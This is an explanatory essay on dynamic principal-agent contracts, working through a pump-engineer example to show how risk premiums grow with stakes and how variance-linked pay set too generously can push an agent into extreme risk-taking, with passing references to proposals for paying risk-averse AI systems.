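# Paying an agent for the risk of each stage: dynamic contracts and extreme risk-taking

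## Delegated work, risk and the ways to pay for it

When someone delegates a risky task to an agent, the two have to agree on who bears the risk and what reason the agent has to do the job well. Contract theory is the branch of economics that studies such agreements. A dynamic contract covers a task that unfolds over time, so pay can depend on what happens along the way. Most people dislike risk, so a contract that exposes the agent to it has to compensate for that. The form of this compensation affects how much risk the agent then takes.

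Suppose a water pump manufacturer hires a freelance engineer to develop a new model and then test it. Both sides learn the result of the first stage before the second begins, and in each stage the engineer can choose a safe or a risky method. In development, the safe method is to adapt the existing pump, which is certain to add $400 to the product's value. The risky method is to create a new design, which is equally likely to add $1,000 or nothing. In testing, a routine test is certain to add $400, while a demanding test for a higher grade of certificate is equally likely to add $1,000 or nothing. The risky method adds $500 on average in each stage, so a manufacturer that cares only about averages wants the engineer to use it both times.

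### Who knows what, and what a contract must achieve

The manufacturer is the principal, the party that delegates the task, and the engineer is the agent, the party that carries it out. In his Nobel lecture in economics, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) mentions other examples of this relationship, such as lawyers acting for clients, doctors treating patients and chief executives serving a board.

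The manufacturer sees what each stage adds to the pump's value but does not see the engineer's work. If a stage adds nothing, the new design may have failed, or the engineer may have idled. Economists call this moral hazard, where the principal cannot see what the agent does and so cannot pay for it directly. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016) traces it to a conflict of interests combined with imperfect observation, and gives motor insurance as an example. An insurer that could see every careless act would fully cover accidents not caused by carelessness. Since it cannot, it makes the driver pay part of the loss.

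Any contract the manufacturer offers has to pass two tests. The engineer must prefer it to the best alternative, say equally laborious repair work for a sure $70. This is the participation constraint. And among all the things the engineer could do under the contract, the one the manufacturer wants must be the one the engineer likes best, which is the incentive constraint. In Holmström's notation the agent puts in effort e at a personal cost c(e), the task yields a result x, the contract pays s(x), and the agent could get utility U elsewhere:

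- Incentive constraint: E[u(s(x)) | e] − c(e) is at least as large as E[u(s(x)) | e′] − c(e′), whatever other effort e′ the agent might choose
- Participation constraint: E[u(s(x)) | e] − c(e) is at least U

The principal looks for the contract that satisfies both constraints and leaves it the most after paying the agent. Holmström assumes that the two sides hold the same beliefs about the odds and that the principal knows the agent's preferences, so the principal can predict what the agent will do even though it cannot watch. He also concludes from the participation constraint that the principal ultimately pays for any risk it puts on the agent, because an agent who faces more risk will not sign without more pay.

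Many contracts must also limit how much the agent can lose. The engineer has few savings and cannot hand over thousands of dollars if the pump fails. This restriction, called limited liability, puts a floor under the agent's pay. An example by the economist James Mirrlees, retold by Holmström, shows why the floor matters. Suppose results follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and the agent's utility can fall without limit. The principal can then get as close as it likes to the ideal outcome by paying a flat wage and threatening an ever harsher, ever less likely punishment for terrible results. Holmström calls the example extremely unrealistic, and a floor under pay rules the scheme out. *A Continuous-Time Version of the Principal-Agent Problem* (Sannikov, 2007) includes such a floor by never letting the agent's pay drop below zero.

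### What a gamble costs the person who bears it

Economists usually start from expected utility to describe how much the engineer dislikes a gamble. A utility function u gives a number to each level of wealth, and the agent ranks gambles by the probability-weighted average of those numbers. If each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, the agent is risk-averse.

The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure sum that the agent values exactly as much as the gamble. The risk premium is the gamble's average payoff minus its certainty equivalent. *The Theory of Risk Aversion* (HET Website) describes it as the most income the agent would give up to be rid of the risk. The idea goes back to Pratt's 1964 paper *Risk aversion in the small and in the large* (reprinted as Pratt, 2013). The premium is positive for a risk-averse agent, zero for a risk-neutral one and negative for a risk-seeking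 one.

One utility function makes the sums especially simple:

u(w) = 1 − exp(−αw)

Here w is wealth and α is the coefficient of absolute risk aversion; a higher α means a stronger dislike of risk. An agent with this function has constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA. The value of α used below, 0.01 with wealth in dollars, comes from Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal for paying AI systems.

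If the engineer gets a share b of 10% of the value each stage adds, the safe method pays $40. The risky method pays $100 or $0 with equal probability, an average of $50. The utility of $0 is 0 and the utility of $100 is 1 − exp(−1), about 0.632, so the gamble's expected utility is 0.316. The certainty equivalent CE satisfies 1 − exp(−0.01 × CE) = 0.316, so it is about $38, and the risk premium is about $12.

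So the engineer takes the safe $40. The manufacturer gives up $100 of average value in that stage because the engineer avoids a risk that would cost the engineer only $12. Both could gain if the manufacturer paid the engineer to take the risk.

CARA makes tasks in stages easier to analyze because the agent's attitude to a gamble doesn't depend on its wealth. Adding a sure sum to every outcome of a gamble raises its certainty equivalent by exactly that sum. An engineer who has just earned $100 in development therefore views the testing stage exactly as one who earned nothing would. If the stages' results are independent, their certainty equivalents can be added together. Forethought concedes that CARA is a bad model of human preferences, since people tend to accept bigger gambles as they get richer.

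### The variance shortcut

There is a quick way to estimate the premium, and most of the theory of risky pay leans on it:

risk premium ≈ (α/2) × variance of pay

The textbook chapter *Risk Aversion* derives the risk premium as follows. Let μ be the average payoff. Near μ, the utility of the certainty equivalent (CE) is roughly u(μ) + u′(μ)(CE − μ). The gamble's expected utility is roughly u(μ) + ½u″(μ) × variance, because the deviations from the average cancel out and only their squares remain. Setting the two equal gives a premium of half the variance times −u″(μ)/u′(μ). Under CARA, that ratio equals α at every level of wealth.

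The derivation ignores everything about a gamble except its average and its variance, which is harmless when the gamble is small. "Small" here means small compared with 1/α, or $100 for the engineer. The exact figures show how fast the shortcut fails beyond that:

| Even odds of $0 or | Average | Certainty equivalent | Exact premium | (α/2) × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $5 | $4.875 | $0.125 | $0.125 |
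| $100 | $50 | $37.99 | $12.01 | $12.50 |
| $1,000 | $500 | $69.31 | $430.69 | $1,250 |

The estimate in the last row is absurd, since nobody would pay $1,250 to escape a gamble that cannot lose money. The exact premium is smaller but still large, and it can grow without limit as the stakes rise. Holmström shows that selling the project to the agent for a fixed price, and letting the agent keep whatever it earns, solves the whole incentive problem when the agent is risk-neutral. The manufacturer cannot rely on such a sale because the engineer is risk-averse and would pay no more than about $69 for the stage in the last row, which is worth $500 on average.

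The shortcut is exact for risks of any size when the agent has CARA preferences and pay is normally distributed. Holmström's standard model uses both assumptions. The agent gets a fixed sum plus a share b of output, and the charge for bearing risk is (α/2) × b² × the variance of output. Because the share is squared, halving it cuts the charge to a quarter.

### Four ways to pay the engineer

**On the final outcome only.** The manufacturer could wait until both stages are over and pay according to the pump's total value. If it pays 10% of the total, the engineer gets the same money as from 10% of each stage. If it instead pays a $100 bonus only when the total reaches $1,400, the engineer's choice of test depends on how development went. An engineer whose new design has already added $1,000 will run the routine test and collect the bonus. One who took the safe option in development has only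 $400 and must take the demanding test to have any chance. After a failed design, the target is out of reach and the engineer has no reason to work.

Holmström describes salespeople doing much the same thing. Near the end of the month, those who have hit their target, or are too far behind to reach it, push sales into the next month. He and Paul Milgrom showed that if the agent has CARA preferences and effort costs the agent money, the best contract in a simple repeated sales task pays the same base and the same bonus per sale in every period. Total pay is then linear in total sales, regardless of when the sales occurred.

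**Paying on each stage's result** is the method in the worked example, where the engineer plays safe with a 10% share. The usual remedy is to lower the share and add a fixed fee. At 5%, the safe method pays $20 and the risky one pays $50 or $0, which the engineer values at about $22, so the engineer picks the risky method. Two such stages are worth about $44 to the engineer, so the manufacturer must add a fixed fee of a little over $26 to match the repair work.

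The drawback is effort, since an engineer who keeps 5 cents of each extra dollar has less reason to work hard than one who keeps 10. In Holmström's model, where the agent chooses only how hard to work, the best compromise is

b = 1 / (1 + α × variance of output × c″)

where c″ measures how quickly extra effort becomes more costly to the agent. The share falls as the agent grows more risk-averse or output grows noisier. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences draws the practical lesson that pay in high-risk industries should lean towards a fixed salary.

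**A fixed premium for the risk expected at a stage.** The manufacturer could keep the 10% share, assume that the engineer will take the risky method, and add $12 to the pay for each stage to cover the risk. This makes the contract more attractive, but the engineer still prefers the safe method, which is now worth $52, to the risky one, which is worth $50. A payment that doesn't depend on the engineer's choice can satisfy the participation constraint, but it doesn't help satisfy the incentive constraint.

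People do seem to ask for premiums of this sort. *Against the Odds!* (Corgnet, Hernan-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which subjects stated the lowest fixed pay they would accept at different shares of a risky output. The results supported the predicted trade-off between risk and incentives, for which earlier evidence was thin. Two laboratory studies had found that noisier output lowered the share by only about 8% and 13%, and another had found no such effect. In the 2023 experiment, the trade-off appeared even among subjects who sought risk. A theory in which people misjudge or reweight probabilities predicts this, but the standard theory, expected utility, does not. The $12 premium comes from a model, and a real engineer might ask for more or less.

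**With a premium tied to the risk actually taken**, the manufacturer adds the $12 only when the engineer uses the risky method. The safe method is still worth $40 to the engineer, but the risky one is now worth $50, so the engineer takes the risk. After paying the premium, the manufacturer keeps about $438 per stage on average, compared with $360 when the engineer uses the safe method. A bonus of just over $2 would have been enough to change this one choice, but the full $12 makes the engineer value the risky method at its average pay, as a risk-neutral person would.

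The manufacturer needs a way to measure the risk. It might inspect the method or look at how widely results vary, since a result far from $400 in either direction suggests the risky method. A payment that rises with the measured variability of results is called a variance payment. Holmström's informativeness principle gives some support for using one. Under that principle, a further signal is worth including in a contract exactly when it carries extra information about what the agent did.

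### The puzzle

Of the four ways to pay for risk, the last, a variance payment, compensates the agent most exactly, because the engineer receives the premium only when bearing the risk. It is also the only one that directly pays the agent more for taking more risk. Under a plain share, extra variability only hurts a risk-averse agent, so the agent has a reason to limit it. A variance payment offsets that harm, and if it is too generous, the agent profits from adding variability.

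In his lecture, Holmström warns about paying for something that agents can manufacture. The American bank Wells Fargo rewarded its branch managers for selling customers more products and measured their sales daily. As the bank tightened the targets, some managers opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. These accounts raised measured performance and earned bonuses but brought the bank almost no profit. Variability is even easier to produce than fake accounts, because an agent only has to pick a riskier method.

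Suppose the engineer has a third option in development, an untried design that adds $3,000 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. It adds $300 on average, less than the safe method, and its results vary far more than those of the other two options. From here on, extreme risk means choosing the most variable option available even where it lowers the average result. On a plain 10% share, the engineer values the untried design at about $10 and doesn't choose it. An engineer whose pay also rises with variability may choose it, if the payment for the added risk more than makes up for both that risk and the lower average pay.

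## How large the premium for a risky stage can become

To tell whether a payment for risk is too generous, the manufacturer needs to know the smallest payment that would compensate for it. That minimum can be many times the average loss, and in some cases no payment is enough.

### The sum that makes up for a possible loss

Suppose the demanding test has a 1% chance of wrecking the engineer's own measuring equipment, worth $1,000. In general, let an agent with wealth w face a loss L with probability q, and let the manufacturer pay a sum s whatever happens. The agent ends up with w + s − L if the loss occurs and w + s if it doesn't. Under CARA, the expected utility is

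1 − exp(−α(w + s)) × (1 − q + q exp(αL))

The payment is exactly enough when this equals 1 − exp(−αw), the agent's utility without the risk or the payment. Wealth cancels out, which leaves

s = (1/α) ln(1 − q + q exp(αL))

This sum covers both the average loss, qL, and the risk premium. With α at 0.01, as before, a 1% chance of a loss gives these figures:

| Possible loss | Average loss | Sum required | Average loss + (α/2) × variance |
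|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $0.10 | $0.105 | $0.105 |
| $100 | $1 | $1.70 | $1.50 |
| $1,000 | $10 | $539.93 | $59.50 |
| $2,000 | $20 | $1,539.48 | $218.00 |

The engineer needs about $540 to risk the equipment, 54 times the average loss. If the equipment is worth twice as much, the sum almost triples, to about $1,540. Zeckhauser and Keeler (1970), in *Another Type of Risk Aversion*, named this pattern size-of-risk aversion. In their example, someone who would pay $130 to insure against a 10% chance of losing $1,000 would pay more than $260 if the possible loss were $2,000. They proved that CARA agents always behave this way. One who would pay $130 in the first case would pay about $339 in the second.

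The variance shortcut was far too high for the even gamble on $1,000 in the previous section, but here it is far too low. A rare, large loss adds little to the variance and a great deal to the agent's expected loss of utility. Once L is several times larger than (1/α) ln(1/q), the exact formula is very close to

s ≈ L − (1/α) ln(1/q)

So each extra dollar of possible loss adds about a dollar to the payment, while making the loss less likely reduces it only slowly. The payment is about $461 less than the full loss when the chance of loss is 1%, and about $1,382 less when the chance is one in a million. An agent facing a one-in-a-million chance of losing $2,000 must still be paid about $619, though the average loss is a fifth of a cent.

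Few people would ask for that much, because few are as risk-averse as α = 0.01 implies. Under logarithmic utility, a common alternative to CARA, the coefficient of absolute risk aversion is 1 divided by wealth, so 0.01 describes someone with $100. At α = 0.0001, the engineer would risk the $1,000 equipment for $10.51. The same pattern holds at every α, but the less risk-averse the agent is, the larger the possible loss must be before the payment rises well above the average loss.

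A sure payment never needs to exceed L, however risk-averse the agent is, because an agent who has received L in advance is at least as well off as before even if the loss occurs. This holds with or without CARA utility, and for gambles with many outcomes the ceiling is the largest possible loss. *Monotone Additive Statistics* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2021) notes that a CARA agent's certainty equivalent tends to the worst possible outcome as risk aversion grows, so the required payment approaches the ceiling. At α = 0.1, the engineer needs $954 to risk losing $1,000.

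The premium has a ceiling only if there is a largest possible loss, the agent receives the payment whatever happens, and money can make up for the harm. If any of these conditions fails, the agent may refuse every finite payment.

### Losses with a long tail

Repair bills have no obvious maximum. Suppose they follow an exponential distribution, in which small bills are the most common and large ones become steadily rarer. If the average bill is m, the required sum is

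s = −(1/α) ln(1 − αm), as long as αm is below 1

At α = 0.01 this comes to about $69 for an average bill of $50, $230 for $90 and $461 for $99. At $100 it is infinite. The agent's loss of utility from a bill of size x grows in proportion to exp(αx), while the probability of such a bill shrinks in proportion to exp(−x/m). Once m reaches 1/α, the probability no longer shrinks faster than the loss grows, so the expected loss is infinite.

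Some distributions have even thicker tails. With lognormal losses, for instance, the sum is infinite for every positive α, even though the losses have a finite average and variance.

Real losses have a maximum, if only because an agent can go bankrupt. This cap makes the sum finite, but the sum can depend heavily on where the cap is. If the average bill before the cap is $100, the sum is about $462 with a cap of $10,000 and about $921 with a cap of $1 million. If the average is $200, a cap of $10,000 gives a sum of about $5,069, roughly half the cap. The manufacturer would do much better to lower the cap than to pay this sum. If it covers the part of any bill above $1,000, it takes on an average cost of about $1.35, and the sum the engineer needs falls to about $569. However, the engineer then has less reason to prevent the largest losses.

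Another way to keep the premium finite would be to describe the agent's dislike of risk with a formula that never becomes infinite. *Two Moments for Risk-Monotone Additive Statistics* (Whitmeyer, 2026) considers certainty equivalents that are finite for every risk with a finite variance, add up across independent risks, and never rise under a mean-preserving spread, a change that makes results more variable without changing their average. It shows that the only ones are the average minus a nonnegative constant times the variance. The proof starts from an earlier result about two bounded risks with equal averages but different variances. Adding the same independent background risk to both can make the one with the larger variance a mean-preserving spread of the other. Because certainty equivalents add up, the background risk then cancels out of the comparison, so only the variance matters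 for risks with the same average.

The variance shortcut is therefore the only rule for a risk-averse agent that passes all three tests, but it gives absurd answers. At α = 0.01 it values even odds of $1,000 or nothing at minus $750, so the agent would pay up to $750 to escape a gamble that cannot lose money. Mu and colleagues cite a proof that if a certainty equivalent must also never rank a gamble below one that always pays less, it can only be the plain average. An agent who dislikes risk, whose premiums add up and who always prefers more money to less must therefore face some finite-variance risks that no payment can cover.

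### Pay that arrives only after success

A manufacturer often pays only if the whole project works. Suppose an agent could earn $100 for sure elsewhere, each stage has an independent 5% chance of failing, and the agent gets nothing if any stage fails. With n stages, the chance of success is p = 0.95ⁿ. The agent accepts a payment x for success if p(1 − exp(−αx)) is at least 1 − exp(−100α), the utility of the sure $100. At α = 0.01, that utility is 0.632.

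| Stages | Chance of success | Pay required on success | Average cost to the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | $109 | $104 |
| 4 | 81% | $150 | $122 |
| 8 | 66% | $305 | $203 |
| 9 | 63% | No sum suffices | – |

CARA utility never exceeds 1, so even an unlimited prize gives the agent an expected utility of no more than p. At nine stages p is 0.630, just below the agent's guaranteed utility of 0.632. The limit comes later when the alternative is less attractive. An engineer who would otherwise do the $70 repair work could be paid enough for thirteen stages but not for fourteen.

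Forethought works out a similar case in which the alternative is also a gamble. An agent with the same α would trade a 50% chance of an enormous prize for a 51% chance of about $394. If the second chance were only 50.1%, the agent would need about $622, and the required sum grows without limit as that chance falls toward 50%. In payment schedules that make a risk-averse agent act as if it were risk-neutral, some payments grow without limit by design.

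The limit at nine stages comes from the shape of the utility function. A risk-neutral agent would accept about $159 for the nine-stage project. An agent with logarithmic utility and $100 in savings would also accept a finite sum, about $200, although its coefficient of risk aversion starts at the same 0.01. Logarithmic utility has no upper bound, so a large enough prize can always make up for a chance of getting nothing.

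The manufacturer can also avoid the limit by paying the agent something even for failure. If it guarantees the agent $1, a bonus of about $584 for success is enough. If it guarantees $50, the bonus falls to about $98, and the guarantee and bonus together cost about $112 on average. The guarantee helps so much because it pays the agent even after failure, when the agent values money most. But the smaller bonus also gives the agent less reason to work.

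The same limit applies to bets that can lose money. With α at 0.01, no prize is large enough to make up for an even chance of losing $70. In an extreme version described by the economist Paul Samuelson (1963) in *Risk and Uncertainty*, someone at bare subsistence might refuse any bet that could lose money, however good the odds. A larger prize would not change this person's mind, but an advance payment covering the whole loss would.

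### Harm that money cannot offset

An advance payment works only when money can replace what the agent loses. For example, it cannot undo a permanent injury caused by a test.

A simple way to model this is to subtract a fixed amount of utility, D, if the injury happens, on top of the usual CARA utility of money. Take an agent with no wealth. A payment s then has to satisfy

1 − exp(−αs) ≥ qD

The left side is always below 1, so no payment is enough once qD reaches 1. If D = 50 and α = 0.01, the agent needs about $69 to accept a 1% chance of injury and about $300 to accept 1.9%, and refuses a 2% chance at any price. In this model, a richer agent starts refusing any payment at a lower chance of injury, because extra money adds less to its utility while the injury lowers it just as much.

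The value of D is an assumption, and a different utility function would move the limit or remove it. But where harm of this kind is possible, reducing q can make it possible to hire the agent when no increase in pay would. At D = 50, no payment is enough when the chance of injury is 2%, but $69 is enough if a safety measure cuts that chance to 1%.

### Adding premiums over stages

Most projects expose the agent to several risks. If the losses X and Y are independent, the average of exp(α(X + Y)) equals the average of exp(αX) times the average of exp(αY). Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so the total payment is the sum of the payments for each stage. Ten independent stages, each with a 1% chance of a $1,000 loss, require about $540 each, or $5,400 in total.

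This is not a quantity discount, although many people expect one. Samuelson once offered some colleagues a bet on a coin toss, in which they would win $200 or lose $100. One refused but said he would accept a hundred such bets. The hundred bets are appealing because, as Stefánsson (2020) points out in *The Tragedy of the Risk Averse*, they have an average gain of $5,000 and only about a 0.04% chance of losing money. Samuelson nevertheless proved that an expected-utility maximizer who would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth the sequence could lead to must refuse the whole sequence. Whatever the first 99 bets bring, this person would rather not take the hundredth, so 99 bets are better than a hundred, 98 are better than 99, and so on down to none.

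The engineer values one such bet at about minus $36, so a hundred of them are worth about minus $3,554. A CARA agent accepts the bet, or any number of independent copies, only if the agent's risk aversion α is below about 0.0048.

Dividing a risk into smaller pieces does reduce the premium. Samuelson suggested that his colleague should have asked for a hundred bets of $2 against $1. The engineer would value those at about $49 in total, close to their average of $50. Likewise, each owner of an insurer bears less risk if more owners share the same ships, whereas insuring more ships doesn't reduce the insurer's total risk. The manufacturer therefore has reason to split one large exposure into small independent ones. Covering a single 1% chance of losing $1,000 costs $540, while covering ten independent 1% chances of losing $100 each costs about $17 in total.

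The stages must be independent for their premiums to add up. Suppose each stage changes the agent's pay by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of $50, which calls for a premium of $12.50 per stage. Ten independent stages then require a total premium of $125. If every pair of stages has a correlation of 0.5, the total is about $688. If the same shock hits all ten, it is $1,250, because the premium then grows with the square of the number of stages. Negative correlation lowers the total, since a bad result in one stage tends to come with a good result in another. Mu and colleagues note that the plain average is the only certainty equivalent that adds up for all risks, including correlated ones.

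The manufacturer can still work out the pay one stage at a time when stages are correlated. Backhoff and Horst (2014), in *Conditional Analysis and a Principal-Agent Problem*, study an investor who delegates a portfolio to a manager over several periods. They assume that preferences are consistent over time and that a sum already known for certain simply adds to the value of whatever is still uncertain. CARA satisfies both conditions. The contract then splits into one-period problems, which they solve from the last period back to the first. When stages are correlated, an early result also changes the expected value of later stages, so the early stage is riskier than its own payoff suggests.

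Without CARA, the premium depends on what the agent has already earned. Pratt showed in 1964 that if an agent's absolute risk aversion falls as it gets richer, so does the premium it needs for a given gamble. Under logarithmic utility, an agent with $1,100 needs about $24.50 to accept a 1% chance of losing $1,000. With $2,000 it needs about $13.80, and with $10,000 about $10.50. The second stage therefore costs less to staff if the first succeeds and more if it fails. This dependence on earnings also weakens Samuelson's result, as he acknowledged in a footnote. A long sequence of bets may be worth taking even though a single bet is not, if winning the early bets would make the later ones acceptable.

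The risks still ahead can also affect the premium for a stage. *Risk Aversion with Random Initial Wealth* (Kihlstrom, Romer and Williams, 1981) shows that the more risk-averse of two people would give up more average wealth to remove one risk while keeping another, independent one. This holds if at least one of them has risk aversion that doesn't increase with wealth. CARA meets this condition, and under CARA the remaining risk doesn't affect the premium.

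Stefánsson considers a person who, contrary to expected utility theory, refuses each single bet but likes the bundle of a hundred. He argues that if the bets come one at a time, this person will refuse every one, because people cannot bind their future selves to accept the rest. By the same reasoning, an engineer who can leave between stages may like the project as a whole but still walk away from a stage unless the pay for that stage covers its risk.

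### Weak evidence and the size of rewards

Rewards can also become very large because results are weak evidence of effort. This effect is separate from the risk premium and arises even when the agent is risk-neutral.

Suppose careful work raises the chance of success from p₀ to p₁ and costs the agent c in utility. Let u(S) and u(F) be the utility of the agent's pay after success and after failure. Working gives the agent p₁u(S) + (1 − p₁)u(F) − c, while idling gives p₀u(S) + (1 − p₀)u(F). The agent works if

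u(S) − u(F) ≥ c / (p₁ − p₀)

The utility gap between success and failure must be at least the cost of effort divided by the amount by which effort raises the probability of success. As that amount approaches zero, the required gap grows without limit.

For a risk-neutral engineer, utility is money. If careful work costs $10 and raises the chance of success from 49% to 50%, the bonus for success must be $1,000. The manufacturer then pays $500 on average to motivate $10 of effort. It could recover $490 by charging the engineer for the job in advance, but limited liability may rule that out, in which case the engineer keeps the surplus.

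For a CARA engineer, the gap can be impossible to reach. Suppose the engineer starts with nothing, a failed project pays nothing, and careful work costs 0.1 in utility, about as much as the engineer would gain from the first $10.50 of pay:

| Increase in the chance of success | Utility gap required | Bonus required |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percentage points | 0.20 | $22 |
| 20 points | 0.50 | $69 |
| 11 points | 0.91 | $240 |
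| 10 points | 1.00 | No sum suffices |

The manufacturer can widen the gap between pay for success and pay for failure by fining the engineer for failure, if the engineer can afford it. But a careful engineer sometimes fails too, so the manufacturer has to pay for the risk of a fine as it would for any other possible loss. Alternatively, it can offer weaker incentives and accept less effort, a trade-off that continuous-time contract models make precise.

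The principal can address the problem directly by getting better evidence of the quality of the work. Forethought points out that a principal who cannot tell good work from bad cannot pay more for the good work, and suggests auditing a few parts in depth or postponing payment until the results are clear. Postponing payment means the principal has to pay more. An agent who discounts future pay by 10% a year and would accept $394 now needs about $633 if the money comes five years later. For the pump, the manufacturer might hold back the bonus until the first units have run for a year, but it would have to weigh the cost of that delay against how much it would learn about the engineer's work.

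## When compensation for risk becomes a reason to seek it

The calculations in the previous section assume that the principal knows how much the agent dislikes risk, but in practice the principal has to guess. If the payment is fixed in advance, a wrong guess means the principal overpays or loses the agent. If the payment rises with the risk taken, a wrong guess can also change how much risk the agent takes.

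### How a small overpayment works

Suppose one stage's output is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the agent can choose any σ without affecting μ. The agent receives a share b of output plus a variance payment. The agent's coefficient of risk aversion is α, but the principal believes it is A and pays ½Ab²σ², the exact risk premium for an agent whose coefficient is A.

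Under CARA, the certainty equivalent of an uncertain payment Y is −(1/α) ln E[exp(−αY)], as Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) write it in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, a study of AI systems trained to dislike risk. When Y is a share b of normally distributed output, E[exp(−αY)] equals exp(−αbμ + ½α²b²σ²), so the share alone is worth bμ − ½αb²σ² to the agent. The variance payment depends on the σ the agent chooses and not on how the stage turns out, so the agent values it in full. Adding the two gives

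certainty equivalent = bμ + ½(A − α)b²σ²

If A is below α, the payment doesn't fully compensate the agent for the risk, so the agent chooses the lowest σ available. If A equals α, the payment compensates the agent exactly, and the agent is indifferent between all levels of risk. If A is above α, every increase in σ makes the agent better off, so it wants as much risk as it can get.

Take α = 0.01, A = 0.012 and b = ½, so that the principal overestimates the agent's risk aversion by a fifth:

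| σ | Cost of the risk to the agent | Variance payment | Agent's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $12.50 | $15 | $2.50 |
| 300 | $112.50 | $135 | $22.50 |
| 1,000 | $1,250 | $1,500 | $250 |
| 10,000 | $125,000 | $150,000 | $25,000 |

Raising σ from 100 to 1,000 increases the agent's gain from $2.50 to $250 and the principal's cost from $15 to $1,500. The principal gets nothing in return, because average output stays the same.

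A smaller error reduces the agent's gain but doesn't change its choice. At A = 0.0101, the agent gains only $12.50 from choosing σ = 1,000, but it still prefers that to any smaller risk. Even a correct guess doesn't protect the principal, because the agent is then indifferent between levels of risk and has no reason to avoid useless risk. The principal would pay $12.50 at σ = 100 and $1,250 at σ = 1,000 for the same average output.

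This one-stage argument and the numerical examples below are illustrations built from the CARA formula, not published results. The closest published statement is in *Moral Hazard in Dynamic Risk Management* (Cvitanić, Possamaï and Touzi, 2015), which studies a manager running an investor's portfolio in continuous time. The manager's pay can include a sum for each unit of measured variance. Part of this sum exactly offsets the manager's dislike of risk, ½αb² in the notation used here, and the rest is an excess. The manager also bears a cost for moving the portfolio away from its initial level of risk. If the excess rises faster than this cost, the manager's best choice is infinite risk. The paper adds that such a contract cannot be best for the investor. An investor who knows the manager's preferences and costs would therefore never offer it, so this kind of extreme risk-taking can only result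 from a mistake.

### Fixed premiums and premiums linked to risk

Suppose the principal expects σ = 100 and, with the same mistaken guess of A = 0.012, adds a flat $15 to the agent's pay. The agent is $2.50 better off if it takes the expected risk, $15 better off if it takes none, and $1,235 worse off at σ = 1,000. It therefore avoids risk and keeps the $15, just as the engineer would with a fixed $12 per stage.

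Raising the flat sum to $150 or $1,500 doesn't change this choice, because the agent receives the same amount at every level of risk. The principal loses only the excess. Forethought suggests paying AI systems tens, hundreds or even thousands of times the minimum its model requires, partly as a margin for error in case the payer misjudges the systems' risk aversion. That margin is safe for a salary that doesn't rise with the recipient's risk-taking. But multiplying a variance payment by ten would raise A from 0.012 to 0.12, and the agent's gain at σ = 1,000 from $250 to $13,750.

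A fixed premium is enough when the risk comes with the job and the principal only needs someone to accept it. If the principal wants the agent to choose a risky method over a safe one, as in the pump example, the principal may instead tie some of the pay to the risk, which makes overpaying dangerous.

### What has to be true for the agent to gamble

Compensation for risk gives the agent a reason to seek it only if the agent can change σ. A crew laying cable on the seabed cannot choose the weather, so overpaying it for the variance caused by bad weather only raises its wage. An agent that can choose σ can raise it only as far as its options allow. Palomino and Prat (2002), in *Risk Taking and Optimal Contracts for Money Managers*, assume that a manager has little or no ability to sell short (sell borrowed assets). Without that restriction, they explain, the manager could want unbounded risk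 and the contracting problem might have no solution. Their manager seeks risk for a different reason, being risk-neutral with limited liability, but also needs an outside limit on risk.

The payment must also depend on the risk that the agent actually takes, which the principal has to infer from results. Hubert (2020), in *Continuous-time incentives in hierarchies*, points out that the principal cannot estimate the variance in a one-period model, but can in continuous time. A principal with one result per stage could instead pay for the squared gap between the result and the forecast, which equals the variance on average. This payment can make an agent gamble even when its rate looks too low to encourage gambling.

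For example, let α = 0.01 and b = ½, and suppose the principal pays 0.000625 times the squared gap. This corresponds to A = 0.005, half the true α, so the agent should avoid risk. A risk of σ = 100 does leave it about $5 worse off than no risk, but σ = 1,000 leaves it about $38 better off. A terrible result earns a large payment for its distance from the forecast, so the agent can never end up more than $100 below the pay it would get without risk. Because its losses are limited and its gains are not, the agent will prefer a large enough gamble to no risk at any positive rate of payment. The problem fades if the principal can observe output many times within the stage, with continuous-time models as the limiting case, because the squared movements then add up to something close to the variance.

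Another requirement is that the principal overestimates α, which is easy to do. A principal that offers one rate to many agents will overpay some of them. If their coefficients range from 0.005 to 0.015 and the principal sets A at 0.01, it overpays every agent with a coefficient below 0.01. The least risk-averse agents gain the most, so they have the strongest reason to apply. A correct rate can also become too high if the agent doesn't have CARA preferences. Under logarithmic utility, an agent's coefficient falls from 0.01 to 0.005 when its wealth grows from $100 to $200.

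The principal can even know α and still overpay, because the variance formula is exact only for normally distributed pay. The engineer's untried design, which adds $3,000 one time in ten and otherwise nothing, is far from normal. At a 10% share its exact risk premium is about $20, but the formula pays $40.50 with A at the correct 0.01. The table shows what each development method is worth to the engineer, and what the manufacturer keeps on average:

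| Method | Average output | Worth to engineer, A = 0.01 | Worth to engineer, A = 0.012 | Manufacturer keeps, A = 0.012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapt the existing pump | $400 | $40.00 | $40.00 | $360 |
| New design | $500 | $50.49 | $52.99 | $435 |
| Untried design | $300 | $50.48 | $58.58 | $221 |

With the correct α, the engineer prefers the new design to the untried one by one cent. At A = 0.012, the engineer chooses the untried design, and the manufacturer keeps about half of what it would have kept from the new one. When losses are rare and large, the formula sets the payment too low, which makes the agent too cautious.

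### Costs that limit the gamble

So far, risk has cost the agent nothing beyond its dislike of uncertain pay. Usually there is some other cost, such as the work of changing a design. As in the model of Cvitanić and colleagues, suppose that σ starts at σ₀ and that changing it costs the agent ½β(σ − σ₀)², where a higher β means a steeper cost. Suppose also that each unit of σ adds m to average output. For a single source of risk, their formula for the agent's best choice becomes

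σ = (bm + βσ₀) / (β − (A − α)b²), as long as β is greater than (A − α)b²

The denominator shrinks as the overpayment grows. The table gives the agent's choice when β = 0.001, σ₀ = 100 and risk adds nothing to average output, with α and b as before:

| A | Chosen σ | Variance payment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.008 | 67 | $4 |
| 0.010 | 100 | $12.50 |
| 0.012 | 200 | $60 |
| 0.013 | 400 | $260 |
| 0.0139 | 4,000 | $27,800 |
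| 0.014 or more | No limit | – |

The cost makes moderate overpayment survivable. But close to the limit, a small further error in A has an enormous effect.

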